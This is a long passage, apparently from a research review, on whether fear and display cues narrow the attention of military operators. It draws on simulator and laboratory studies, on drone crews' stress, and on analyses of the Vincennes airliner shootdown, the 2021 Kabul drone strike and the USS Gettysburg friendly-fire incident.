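Moving symbols away from the scene may also help. Foyle's group had 32 young adults fly a simulated aircraft along a winding path marked by small pyramids while holding an altitude of 100 feet. A digital altitude reading appeared directly over the path, in one of three places farther away, or not at all. The reading helped them hold their altitude wherever it appeared, but they followed the path less accurately when it was directly over the path than when it was about 8° or more away.

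This is odd, because a reading displayed on top of the path requires no eye movement. Foyle and colleagues suggest that having to move the eyes reminds people to switch attention, whereas people looking at two overlaid things may not realise they are processing only one. On the 60 cm screen in the earlier examples, 8° is about 10 cm. The evidence that overlaying causes harm is modest, because participants followed the path only slightly worse with the overlaid reading than with no reading, and the difference was statistically marginal.

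*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) studied the trade-off between a helmet display, which clutters the view, and a hand-held display, which makes people look away. Wickens and Long found that overlays no longer impaired the detection of unexpected events when their symbols were tied to things in the world, such as a drawn horizon that lies over the real one. A later meta-analysis that Warden and colleagues cite reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that displays of this kind made pilots worse at detecting events the display did not depict. The disagreement matters for video feeds because a box that follows a vehicle is a symbol of this kind.

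### Helmet displays and augmented reality since 2022

Helmet displays require people to aim with their heads, which may take attention from other tasks. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) tested 18 Dutch military pilots in a fighter simulator. The pilots had to keep the wings level as the aircraft rolled, using only a drawn horizon against grey cloud. In some runs, they also had to turn their heads to keep a moving cross inside a circle.

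| Head-aiming task | Stick movements in the wrong direction, per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| Large circle (30° across) | 3.9 |
| Small circle (1.5° across) | 4.9 |

The pilots kept the cross inside the large circle essentially all the time, so this aiming task demanded almost nothing of them. They still made about 40% more errors than in the runs with no head aiming. But turning the head may make it harder to judge which way an aircraft is rolling, so distraction may not explain all of the increase. The experiment also measured only how well pilots did two tasks they knew about, so it didn't test whether they would miss an unexpected object.

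Adding about 54 symbols had no effect on either task, whereas Wickens and Ververs found that clutter hurt performance. The added symbols looked noticeably different from the target cross and carried no information, so pilots could probably ignore them. Marks that resemble one another, such as boxes around armed and unarmed people, would be harder to filter out.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation with three experiments, is the closest recent test of the nuclear device result. Participants searched a wide desktop display, a scene viewed through an augmented-reality headset, or a moving scene in virtual reality. They looked for both a routine target, with or without a cue, and an uncued target that was rarer but more important. Cues made the routine searches faster, and participants tended to follow even incorrect cues.

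Warden found only a trend towards missing the important uncued target when a cue was present. This result is weaker than the 19-point drop in 1998, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The recent work provides stronger evidence that people blindly follow wrong cues. A weapon operator who did this would confirm the wrong vehicle, which is a different error from overlooking a person beside the right one.

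### A marked vehicle and an unmarked civilian

Imagine a drone operator who must decide whether to approve a strike on a lorry in a busy street. The system has drawn a box around the lorry but has not marked a civilian standing near the edge of the frame.

Without the box, the operator would check objects one by one and come across the civilian before the lorry half the time. Suppose that after finding the lorry, the operator checks the rest of the frame half the time, and always notices the civilian when doing so. The operator then has a 75% chance of noticing the civilian without the box. With the box, the operator goes straight to the lorry, so the chance is 50%.

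The system could mark the scene in other ways. If it also marks people, assume that the operator notices every marked person but, having come to rely on the marks, checks for unmarked people only a quarter of the time. If it uses a dashed box to show that it is unsure about the lorry, assume that this prompts the operator to check the rest of the frame 70% of the time.

| What the display marks | Chance that the operator notices the civilian |
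|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| The lorry | 50% |
| The lorry and people, if the system detects 80% of people | 85% |
| The lorry and people, if the system detects 40% of people | 55% |
| The lorry, with a dashed box for uncertainty | 70% |

With these numbers, marking people is better than marking only the lorry if the system detects more than a third of the people, and better than marking nothing only if it detects more than two thirds. The people it misses are likely to be partly hidden or lying down, and an operator would find them hard to see too. Once people are marked, an unmarked patch of street may look as if the system has checked it and found nobody.

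In a crowd, marking everyone would also cover the video in boxes. Researchers don't yet know how many marks people can use. NUI Lab's *AR visual search and cognitive load* describes research for the US Navy on how the number and placement of cues affect search time and errors.

People noticed more uncued targets in the experiment with 75% reliable cues, which gives some support for showing uncertainty. But that experiment varied how often the cues were right, not whether the display showed how sure the system was about each target. A label that gives an 80% chance that an object is a lorry also gives the operator no reason to look at the edge of the frame. Shading the parts of the picture where the system cannot reliably detect people would be more useful, because it would direct the operator to the places that need checking.

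A mark that identifies a target also affects what the operator considers important. In the SEEV model's terms, a box around a lorry raises both its salience and its value. Track symbols on a warship's displays pose a related problem, since crews may rely on the identity the system has assigned.

### Whether threat makes cueing worse

None of these experiments put participants under threat, so they cannot show how fear and cueing combine. Their combined effect would affect how much a designer should worry about a cueing box that only slightly impairs a calm operator's ability to notice uncued objects.

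The 1998 miss rates give a starting point: 28% without a cue nearby and 47% with one. Suppose that fear alone raises the first figure to 40%. There are at least three simple ways in which the two effects could combine:

| How fear and the cue combine | Misses by a frightened operator with a cue |
|---|---|
| The added misses sum (12 points from fear, 19 from the cue) | 59% |
| Fear multiplies misses by the same factor as before (40/28) | 67% |
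| Fear multiplies the chance of noticing by the same factor as before (60/72) | 56% |

Effects that multiply can therefore be worse than effects that add if one counts misses, or slightly better if one counts detections. An experimenter would need to specify the measure before collecting the data.

Arousal-biased competition suggests that fear would make tunneling worse. A box makes the lorry more conspicuous and more relevant, and arousal should strengthen both advantages, leaving less attention for the civilian. Easterbrook's theory is compatible with a smaller combined effect, because an operator who has already stopped searching beyond the box has fewer cues left to lose. Larish and Wickens found in 1991 that a head-up display narrowed pilots' attention when their workload was particularly high, and they speculated that the pilots had fixated on the symbols. This hints that an overlay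 can do more harm under pressure, although the pressure in their study came from workload rather than fear.

A direct test would have four conditions, pairing threat or no threat with cue or no cue. If each operator faced only one surprise, distinguishing 59% from 67% would take about 1,100 operators in each condition.

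## Whether remote operators narrow their attention without being in danger

A pilot in Nevada who flies an armed drone over Syria is in no physical danger. Attentional narrowing could still make this pilot miss a civilian, but only if remote work raises arousal and this kind of arousal reduces the range of cues people use. There is reasonable evidence that a strike raises arousal. The evidence that arousal affects attention comes from studies of other people, such as volunteers in a fake pressure chamber and students trying to spare a stranger an electric shock.

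### Arousal during a flight

Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues measured stress in twelve Italian crew members, six pilots and six sensor operators, as they flew the MQ-9 Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator (*Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission*, 2018). An armband recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. The crew also chewed cotton swabs before the flight, every half hour during it and twice afterwards. The researchers tested the saliva for amylase, an enzyme that increases when the nervous system prepares the body for action.

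Skin conductance was above its pre-flight level from an hour into the flight until half an hour after it ended. Amylase fell early in the flight and peaked 15 minutes after the end. The researchers suggest that the crew were tense before take-off and again around landing. Average anxiety rose from 27.3 to 31.7 on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, class scores below 40 on this scale as low.

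The flight therefore seems to have aroused the crew slightly, but even this is uncertain. The study had no comparison group resting at the same time of day, and amylase normally rises during the day. Pilots responded more strongly than sensor operators according to the paper's abstract, but less strongly according to its discussion. The statistical tests found no reliable difference in how the two groups changed over time. The paper also presents correlations of 0.21 and 0.29 between anxiety and the bodily measures as significant, although a correlation among twelve people has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

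The paper does not mention any weapon strike either, so it indicates at most how a fairly ordinary flight affects a crew.

### Arousal during a strike

Crews describe much stronger reactions when they fire. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with people from the Royal Air Force's Reaper community. Almost all crew members described surges of adrenaline and a racing heart before and during a strike, though for some these faded with experience. In July 2016 Lee sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile onto a fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half minute the missile was in the air, then said, "My heart's beating out of my chest!"

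Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes someone who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised that the body reacted the same way to both, with a dry mouth, tense muscles and a sick feeling. But one very experienced crew member told Lee that he stayed "absolutely cold" and that his heart rate barely moved.

These accounts rely on memory and impressions rather than recordings, and people are poor judges of their own pulse. The accounts are still useful because so many crew members described similar reactions. The arousal also starts before anyone fires. Pilots may start seeking authorisation five or six times for every weapon they release, and most crew members feel a surge of arousal as soon as that process begins. They are therefore already aroused when they have to decide whether the target is the right one and whether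 civilians are nearby.

According to Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who studied drone crews, the pilot then releases the weapon while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target, along with a guidance laser if the weapon needs one. Both watch the video until the engagement ends. If arousal narrows their attention, it probably does so most in these last seconds, when they can still call off the attack, but only if they notice a reason to. Because both are watching the same small area, they may also miss the same thing.

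Arousal doesn't always prevent crews from noticing civilians. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat study finds* (2015) reports that Campo found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought a strike was unwarranted or would cause too much collateral damage. However, his count cannot include cases in which nobody noticed the civilians.

### Fear, excitement and being watched

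The crews' arousal could come from fear, excitement or both. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about 74% of the pilots Campo interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first drone strike, though that reaction was not necessarily fear. One of Lee's interviewees, who had left the Reaper force and missed the thrill, said that police helicopter footage on television still made his heart speed up and made him start planning an attack.

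If van Steenbergen and colleagues are right that attention narrows only under threat, this man's racing heart might not have impaired his attention, but a colleague with the same pulse who dreaded killing a child could miss more.

Crews do have things to fear. They know that an inaccurate shot may kill civilians or friendly troops, and that people in the squadron's operations room, at an air headquarters in Qatar and in intelligence agencies may be watching the same video live. The squadron may also replay the strike at its morning briefing. An audience threatens a person's standing, and *Cognitive tunneling* used this kind of threat to put its volunteers under stress. Lee cites the psychologists Beilock and Carr, who describe an account in which worrying becomes a second task for people under pressure, because they attend to their worries as well as their work. This account resembles attentional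 control theory, and it implies that a crew could miss a civilian while looking directly at the right part of the screen.

### Exhaustion and moral injury

Most surveys of drone crews measure stress that builds up over months. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises a US Air Force survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. So did 44% of pilots and 48% of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, so strikes were probably not the main cause. The researchers mainly blamed long hours, changing shifts, staff shortages and the tedium of watching sensor feeds.

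Scheiman and colleagues studied 72 crew members, about half of one American special operations squadron, who worked five 12-hour shifts in a row followed by two days off. The crew rated their anxiety, stress and alertness before and after a shift, but ratings taken twelve hours apart can easily miss a surge that lasts a few minutes. The study also assessed attention by asking people before the shift how well they could concentrate and switch between tasks, but such self-ratings provide little evidence about attentional narrowing.

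Other studies measure psychological harm. *Drone Personnel* (2017) describes Otto and Webber's study of 709 American drone pilots, about one in twelve of whom had a mental health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011. Their rate of diagnoses did not differ significantly from that of pilots who fly in their aircraft. But Chappelle and McDonald found that 5% of 670 drone pilots had symptoms that put them at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1% of 751 other pilots. The first study measured diagnoses and the second measured symptoms, and many people with symptoms never get a diagnosis.

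Some of the harm is moral injury, which is lasting distress after someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a study in which American intelligence analysts who had seen more graphic events reported more moral injury and traumatic stress. Slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory (2026) also link drone work to anxiety, burnout and sleep problems.

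None of this shows that crews narrow their attention during a strike. Exhaustion is more likely to cause the low-arousal misses of a long, quiet watch. A tired crew might even become more attentive when a strike begins, because their rising arousal would approach the best level for attention before passing it. Counting only the civilians overlooked per shift would mix the two problems together, so a squadron would also need to record whether each miss came during routine watching or just before a strike.

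### A fake pressure chamber

The most direct evidence that attention can narrow without real danger comes from research on divers. *Underwater Work Measurement Techniques* (Weltman, Egstrom and colleagues, 1971) describes two experiments. In the first, novice divers watched for a light at the edge of their vision, sometimes while doing a demanding visual task. On the surface, the task did not affect how well they watched for the light. During dives, some of them became much slower to respond to it. But diving changes the body in many ways, so the researchers looked for a way to create fear on dry land.

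Researchers made a broken altitude chamber look like a high-pressure one. Volunteers inside believed they were descending to the equivalent of 60 feet (18 m) of water. They heard air hissing and saw the pressure gauges move, although the pressure never changed. They worked at their own pace through rings with gaps in them, a standard test of eyesight, while watching for flashes at the edge of a diving mask. A second group did the same tasks outside the chamber.

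Both groups did equally well on the rings, but the people in the chamber detected significantly fewer flashes. Their hearts were beating faster, and a questionnaire indicated "mild" anxiety. So attention can narrow without danger, and it may not take much fear. The Italian drone crew's low anxiety scores are therefore weak evidence that their attention did not narrow.

The comparison was imperfect because the hissing, the moving gauges and the confined space may have distracted the volunteers in the chamber even if they weren't afraid. The experiment also cannot separate the spatial and priority hypotheses, like most experiments with the main task in the centre.

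The experiment also matches remote work only partly, because the volunteers wrongly believed they were at risk, while drone pilots know they are safe. It would apply more directly if fear for other people had the same effect as fear for oneself.

### Sparing another person a shock

Lojowska, Lucchi and Mulckhuyse (2024), in *Threat-induced prosocial behavior*, tested fear for other people with 54 pairs of participants. One member of each pair did a task while the other, a stranger, sat behind a partition. In some blocks of trials, the person doing the task would get an unpleasant shock for performing poorly. In others the stranger would get the shock, and in the rest nobody would.

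In each trial, an asterisk flashed to the left or right of centre. A small striped patch then appeared for 40 milliseconds on the same side or the other, and the participant reported whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. To prevent the shock, participants had to get at least 75% of the trials in a block right and respond no more than about 50 milliseconds slower than their average in training.

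Their pupils were wider when either person was at risk than when nobody was. They also rated their fear for the stranger about as high as their fear for themselves. When the asterisk had drawn their attention to the wrong side, their average response times were:

| Who might get a shock | Time to respond (ms) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 520 |
| The stranger | 511 |
| The participant | 506 |

They were also faster under threat when the asterisk was on the correct side. Accuracy did not change.

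Lojowska and colleagues conclude that people's attention improves when they can protect someone else. A simpler explanation is that participants tried harder when someone might get a shock, because they had no strong reason to hurry otherwise. If the threat had specifically made them better at redirecting their attention, it might have changed how much an asterisk on the wrong side slowed them down, but it did not do so significantly. The researchers accept that readiness to press the key may have contributed.

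The experiment is good evidence that danger to someone else can arouse people who are safe themselves. It cannot show whether they then use fewer cues, because only the patch mattered to the task and it always appeared in one of two places. A drone operator in the same state might find an attacker near friendly troops faster and still overlook a family in the next courtyard.

### Within range of rockets

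People in real danger do not always fix their attention on threats. *Life-Threatening Danger and Suppression of Attention Bias to Threat* describes a study of 131 Israeli civilians during a period of rocket attacks. The researchers measured danger by how much time people had to reach cover. They measured attention with a dot-probe test, in which a negative and a neutral item typically appear together and a dot then replaces one of them. People who respond more slowly when the dot replaces the negative item have probably turned their attention away from it.

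People in more immediate danger tended to turn their attention away from the negative items. They also had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Among those within rocket range, people with more symptoms turned their attention away more strongly.

This finding conflicts with the assumption that danger makes people vigilant for threats, but the test measured where people directed their attention, not how broad it was. Someone who looks away from a threatening item may take in a lot of other information or very little. Participants could also ignore the items on the screen without consequence, whereas a warship's officer cannot safely ignore an incoming missile.

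### Four operators

The theories make different predictions depending on who is in danger and whether the threat is on the screen. The table gives what each implies for four operators:

| Operator | Easterbrook's theory | Attentional control theory | Arousal-biased competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew on another continent | Uses fewer cues as the strike nears, and loses bystanders early if they seem unimportant | Worries about a mistake take attention from the task, if the crew is anxious and not just excited | Sees the target better and a faint bystander worse, even if only excited |
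| The same crew with friendly troops under fire on its screen | Keeps cues about the troops and loses more of the rest | Keeps looking at the gunfire and forgets to check the map | Troops and muzzle flashes draw attention from a motionless civilian |
| Warship crew under missile attack | Stops using tracks that seem unrelated to the missile | Keeps looking at the missile and forgets to recheck altitudes | The missile symbol draws attention from an altitude read-out |
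| Front-line drone pilot whom the enemy is hunting | Loses cues on the video if staying alive has become the main task | Listens for an approaching drone and loses track of the video | A loud noise nearby draws attention from the video |

These are all predictions about displays that the experiments did not use. The interviews support the assumption that a strike raises arousal in the crew on another continent, but they do not measure what the crew misses. This crew is also the best one for testing whether excitement alone narrows attention. Easterbrook's theory and arousal-biased competition imply that it does, but the Leiden group doubts it.

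Remote operators are much more likely to feel threatened when friendly troops are under fire. Blair, a gunship pilot who later flew the Predator, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, stress that watching someone you care about in danger is quite different from being in danger yourself. The troops need not be on the screen, as in the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, when American forces at the airport expected an attack. Lojowska's experiment supports the idea that the drone crew in Kabul would be aroused, but the prediction that they would overlook civilians is untested.

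How a crew understands its job may affect whether its attention narrows. Many of Lee's interviewees saw themselves as protectors of both friendly forces and civilians, which should give civilians a higher priority. But when soldiers are calling for help, protecting them may become so urgent that the crew stops looking for anyone else.

The warship crew most resembles the volunteers in the pressure chamber and those waiting for shocks, because its members are themselves at risk. Those experiments make some narrowing plausible, but they don't show which tracks or read-outs a crew would stop using. The crew also has far more to do than the volunteers did, so its members could miss an airliner even if they weren't afraid.

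The front-line pilot differs from the other three because the danger is not on the display. If the pilot listens for an approaching drone, the whole video becomes a lower priority, even when it fills the pilot's goggles. The rocket study suggests the pilot might instead turn away from signs of danger and concentrate on the video. No experiment described here tests either prediction.

The two drone crews are the easiest to compare, because only the danger to the troops has to change. The same people could watch the same simulated street, with the same number of soldiers and vehicles, in both conditions. To make the danger real, researchers could use Lojowska's method and give a volunteer in the next room a shock whenever the simulated troops were hit. A civilian would walk into the frame once, far from the fighting, and the crew would have to call off the strike.

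## Warnings missed in three military engagements

Nobody has run that experiment, but investigators have examined real engagements in which people fired despite signs that they should not. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets. Humans decided to fire in all three cases, so these cases are only indirect evidence about people who supervise a weapon that selects its own targets.

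### Four questions to ask

Frightened people missed warnings in these engagements, but that does not mean they missed them because of fear. Four questions help to separate the possible causes:

1. Was the warning displayed, or spoken where the person could hear it?
2. Did the person look at it, or listen to the circuit that carried it?
3. Did the person notice it?
4. Did the person then explain it away?

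If the warning never reached the person, attention did not cause the failure. If the person noticed the warning and dismissed it, the mistake was in judgement, although fear can affect judgement too. Only a failure at the second or third question can be due to attentional narrowing, and even that may have another cause, because calm people also fail to look when they have too much to do.

People in the same room may check different information. One officer may voice a doubt about a track whose altitude another has never checked.

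### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The flight was 27 minutes late. US Department of Defense investigators reconstructed what followed from testimony and the ship's data tapes. Times below are local to Bandar Abbas.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
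|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer suggests that it is a commercial flight |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, who has permission to fire, holds off |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The last radio warning goes out soon afterwards |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
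| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Iran Air Flight 655 climbed throughout its flight, but Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had heard that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacking F-14 might. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The military IFF reply probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground. The operator had left his console's range setting at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Aegis itself recorded only a civilian reply. The crew did look at least once for evidence that the aircraft was civilian. Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor checked the airline timetable but could not find the flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and the timetable involved two time zones.

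The large screen also gave a misleading picture of the airliner's route, showing the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The airliner was about three and a half miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but the captain counted its distance from the line as a reason for suspicion.

#### Why nobody corrected the altitude

The consoles displayed the aircraft's altitude, but the captain left the read-outs to his subordinates. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, pointed out that the captain's main adviser on air defence had a read-out directly in front of him. The adviser could have seen at a glance that the aircraft was climbing, but he relied on reports from petty officers instead. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he trusted.

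This is a failure at the second question, but fear is only one possible reason. The adviser also had to report the gun battle and the air picture to headquarters by radio, and the investigators thought this made him less able to assess the aircraft himself.

A petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator was the main source of the "descending" reports. When the aircraft was 15 miles away, he had its altitude about right, at 11,000 feet. He then began to report incorrectly that it was descending, repeating this whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting. He explained that he had wanted to stop the officers from forgetting the aircraft while they fought the boats, which would have been a case of attentional tunneling.

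The investigators considered the possibility that he had confused altitude with range, or had called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. "Eleven, ten, nine" could mean miles or thousands of feet.

The investigators also suggested that stress, "task fixation" and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. This explanation combines different failures. Task fixation would be a failure to look or notice, while distorting data to fit a belief is closer to explaining it away. The medical specialists who advised the investigators reached Bahrain only after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress during the battle. The investigators recommended that the navy study stress in such crews, which it later did.

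It is unclear when the false reports began. Some of the crew remembered hearing them when the airliner was 20 miles away. The petty officer thought he gave the first at 11 miles, or possibly 10. Given its speed, the airliner passed 11 miles about four seconds after the captain turned the key. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

Errors in recall made the record less accurate. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the investigators matched that figure to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea.

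#### The reused track number

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, offers another explanation for the "descending" reports. It rests partly on interviews with Captain Rogers and runs as follows:

1. The Vincennes detected the airliner and gave it track number 4474.
2. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over a shared data link as 4131.
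3. Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft. It kept 4131 and freed 4474, without alerting anyone to the change.
4. Another American ship gave 4474 to a US Navy attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. The British warship HMS Manchester then passed that track to the Vincennes.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and read out the jet's altitude and speed.

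Cox accepts this account and writes that the report was true, but of the wrong aircraft.

The tapes give some support to the idea that the Vincennes's crew mistook another aircraft's data for the airliner's. At 10:22, someone at a console selected track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the aircraft they shot down, but the airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385. However, the ship sent a report that evening giving the speed as 445 knots, which may have influenced their memories.

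Dotterway also compared 18 remembered altitudes with the recorded ones. Those within 2,000 feet of the airliner's true altitude formed a rising line and the rest formed a falling one, which she took as a sign of two aircraft. This is weak evidence because sorting the memories by how well they match the airliner guarantees that one group will follow the airliner's altitude, and ordinary mistakes could account for the other group. Most of the lowest altitudes also date from 10:24, after the jet's track had left the system.

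The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Dotterway's account concerns a different number, 4474, which belonged first to the airliner and then to the jet, so their finding does not rule out that account.

Dotterway concludes that stress mattered less than the navy thought, but the reused number alone does not establish this. The read-out that gave the jet's altitude also gave its distance, 110 miles. An operator who read out the altitude without noticing that the aircraft was some 90 miles too far away was using very few of the available cues. The unannounced change of number is a failure at the first question, but attentional narrowing could still explain the overlooked distance.

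#### Doubts that people voiced, or didn't

At 10:21, an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. Because he had heard it, attentional narrowing cannot explain why it did not change his mind.

On the frigate Sides, a crew member thought the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. One man remembered that he and a colleague had reported this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. According to Cox, the captain of the Sides also decided that it was an airliner, but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that the more advanced ship had a better picture. The investigators recorded only that he judged the aircraft not to be a threat. In either case, the Vincennes crew never received his assessment.

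### Kabul, 29 August 2021

US forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours because they believed it was part of an imminent attack on the airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing there had killed about 170 civilians and 13 American troops. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the drone strike killed three men, including Ahmadi, and seven children.

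Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated. According to the US Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His full report is secret, so the public evidence is mostly a short fact sheet and what he told reporters on 3 November.

Said confirmed that military video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. He had arranged two independent reviews of the footage, and both found the child. But he said the child was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it", according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. He was unsure whether anyone who wasn't looking would have noticed. The Times reporters wrote that if the military had known about the child, it would most likely have at least considered checking the target more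 thoroughly.

The child was therefore visible on the display, but nobody seems to have noticed. It is unknown whether anyone looked at that part of the picture. The published accounts do not say whether the child was near the edge of the frame, so the case cannot be used to distinguish between the spatial and priority hypotheses. Said's description fits priority narrowing, because people who expected a bomber had little reason to search for a child. But it fits ordinary inattentional blindness, which does not require fear, just as well. The reviewers already knew that the strike had killed children, which gave them an advantage over the crew.

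Said mainly blamed a different kind of error, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. In The New York Times' *Video Showed Child in Area Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), he attributes it to a series of assumptions that officials made as they followed the car. For example, the military claimed that the boot held explosives, but these were probably water bottles. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. The mistake was to connect it to that house and that car.

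The watchers saw the car and its load but misinterpreted them, which was a failure at the fourth question. Missing the child was a failure at the second or third. The misinterpretation may have led them to miss the child, because people who are certain about a target may stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

Drone crews often describe strong arousal before a strike, but nobody has published measurements of arousal from this strike. Said found that the planners believed American troops were in imminent danger. That makes fear for those troops plausible, but it doesn't show that fear affected what anyone saw.

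### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of a group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m., hours after the attack, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile turn towards them. It missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

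TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the navy's investigation, which found many equipment faults. In the hours and days before the shootdown, the ship repeatedly lost Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly forces. Its IFF system, which should have identified the jets, was not working. The ship had reduced its main radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also having problems.

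Crew members had seen IFF faults before, but those on duty did not know that the system had failed. A missing reply is normally evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose that a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a returning jet, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 95% of friendly jets, and that missiles never reply. If no reply comes, the chance that the contact is a missile rises from 50% to about 95%. If the system has failed, no friendly jet can reply either, so the chance stays at 50%. A crew that did not know about the fault could reason correctly from the missing reply and still reach the wrong conclusion.

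The calls to cease fire are harder to interpret. TWZ reports that the crew ignored them or did not hear them, and only the second would be a failure to notice. A crew member who did not hear a call may have been listening to another circuit, overloaded, or subject to something like the auditory exclusion that police officers report after shootings. The published account does not give the times of the calls or identify who should have heard them.

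The navy concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Situational awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it is and what it is likely to do next. This conclusion does not identify the cause, because fear can reduce situational awareness by narrowing attention, but faulty IFF can reduce it even in a calm crew.

### The missed warnings side by side

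Applied to the main warnings in the three cases, the four questions give these answers:

| Type of warning | Case | Displayed or spoken? | Looked at or listened to? | Noticed? | Explained away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on video: a child | Kabul | Yes | Unknown | Apparently not | No sign of it |
| Contradictory track: rising altitude | Vincennes | Yes, on console read-outs | Apparently not by the captain or his adviser | By some operators, at least early on | Possibly, by the petty officer |
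| Contradictory track: 4474 is 110 miles away | Vincennes, if Dotterway is right | Yes | Probably | Apparently not | No sign of it |
| Status change: new track number | Vincennes | No alert | – | – | – |
| Status fault: IFF not working | Gettysburg | Those on duty did not know | – | – | – |
| Spoken objection: "possible COMAIR" | Vincennes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dismissed or outweighed |
| Spoken objection: the frigate captain's judgement | Vincennes | Never sent | – | – | – |
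| Spoken objection: calls to cease fire | Gettysburg | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Attentional narrowing may explain why four of the eight warnings were missed: the child, the rising altitude, the jet's distance and the calls to cease fire. The evidence does not establish it for any of them. The warnings about equipment did not reach the people who needed them, so wider attention would not have helped.

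### Narrowing and its rivals

#### Prior belief

In the Kabul and Vincennes cases, the strongest alternative explanation to attentional narrowing is what people already believed. The navy had warned the Vincennes of possible attacks over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Commanders also remembered the mistaken Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark a year earlier.

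Someone can notice a warning, weigh it properly, and still hold the belief it contradicts if that belief was strong to begin with. Suppose the captain was 90% sure that the aircraft was hostile, and that airliners are five times as likely as attackers to be climbing at that distance. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered his certainty to 64%, perhaps not enough to stop him. If attackers are five times as likely as airliners to be descending, a false report of a descent would have raised it to 98%.

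The officials who reviewed the case disagreed in much the same way. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that the altitude would have been decisive. Crist thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

Prior belief and attentional narrowing can both contribute to a missed warning. Belief can affect which cues people check, and arousal may then make them neglect the others even more. To show that fear added to the neglect, an investigator would need to know what people with the same belief do when calm.

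#### Broken equipment

Of the publicly known factors, equipment best explains what happened on the Gettysburg. The navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. But equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody called for a ceasefire and the navy judged that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available to the captain.

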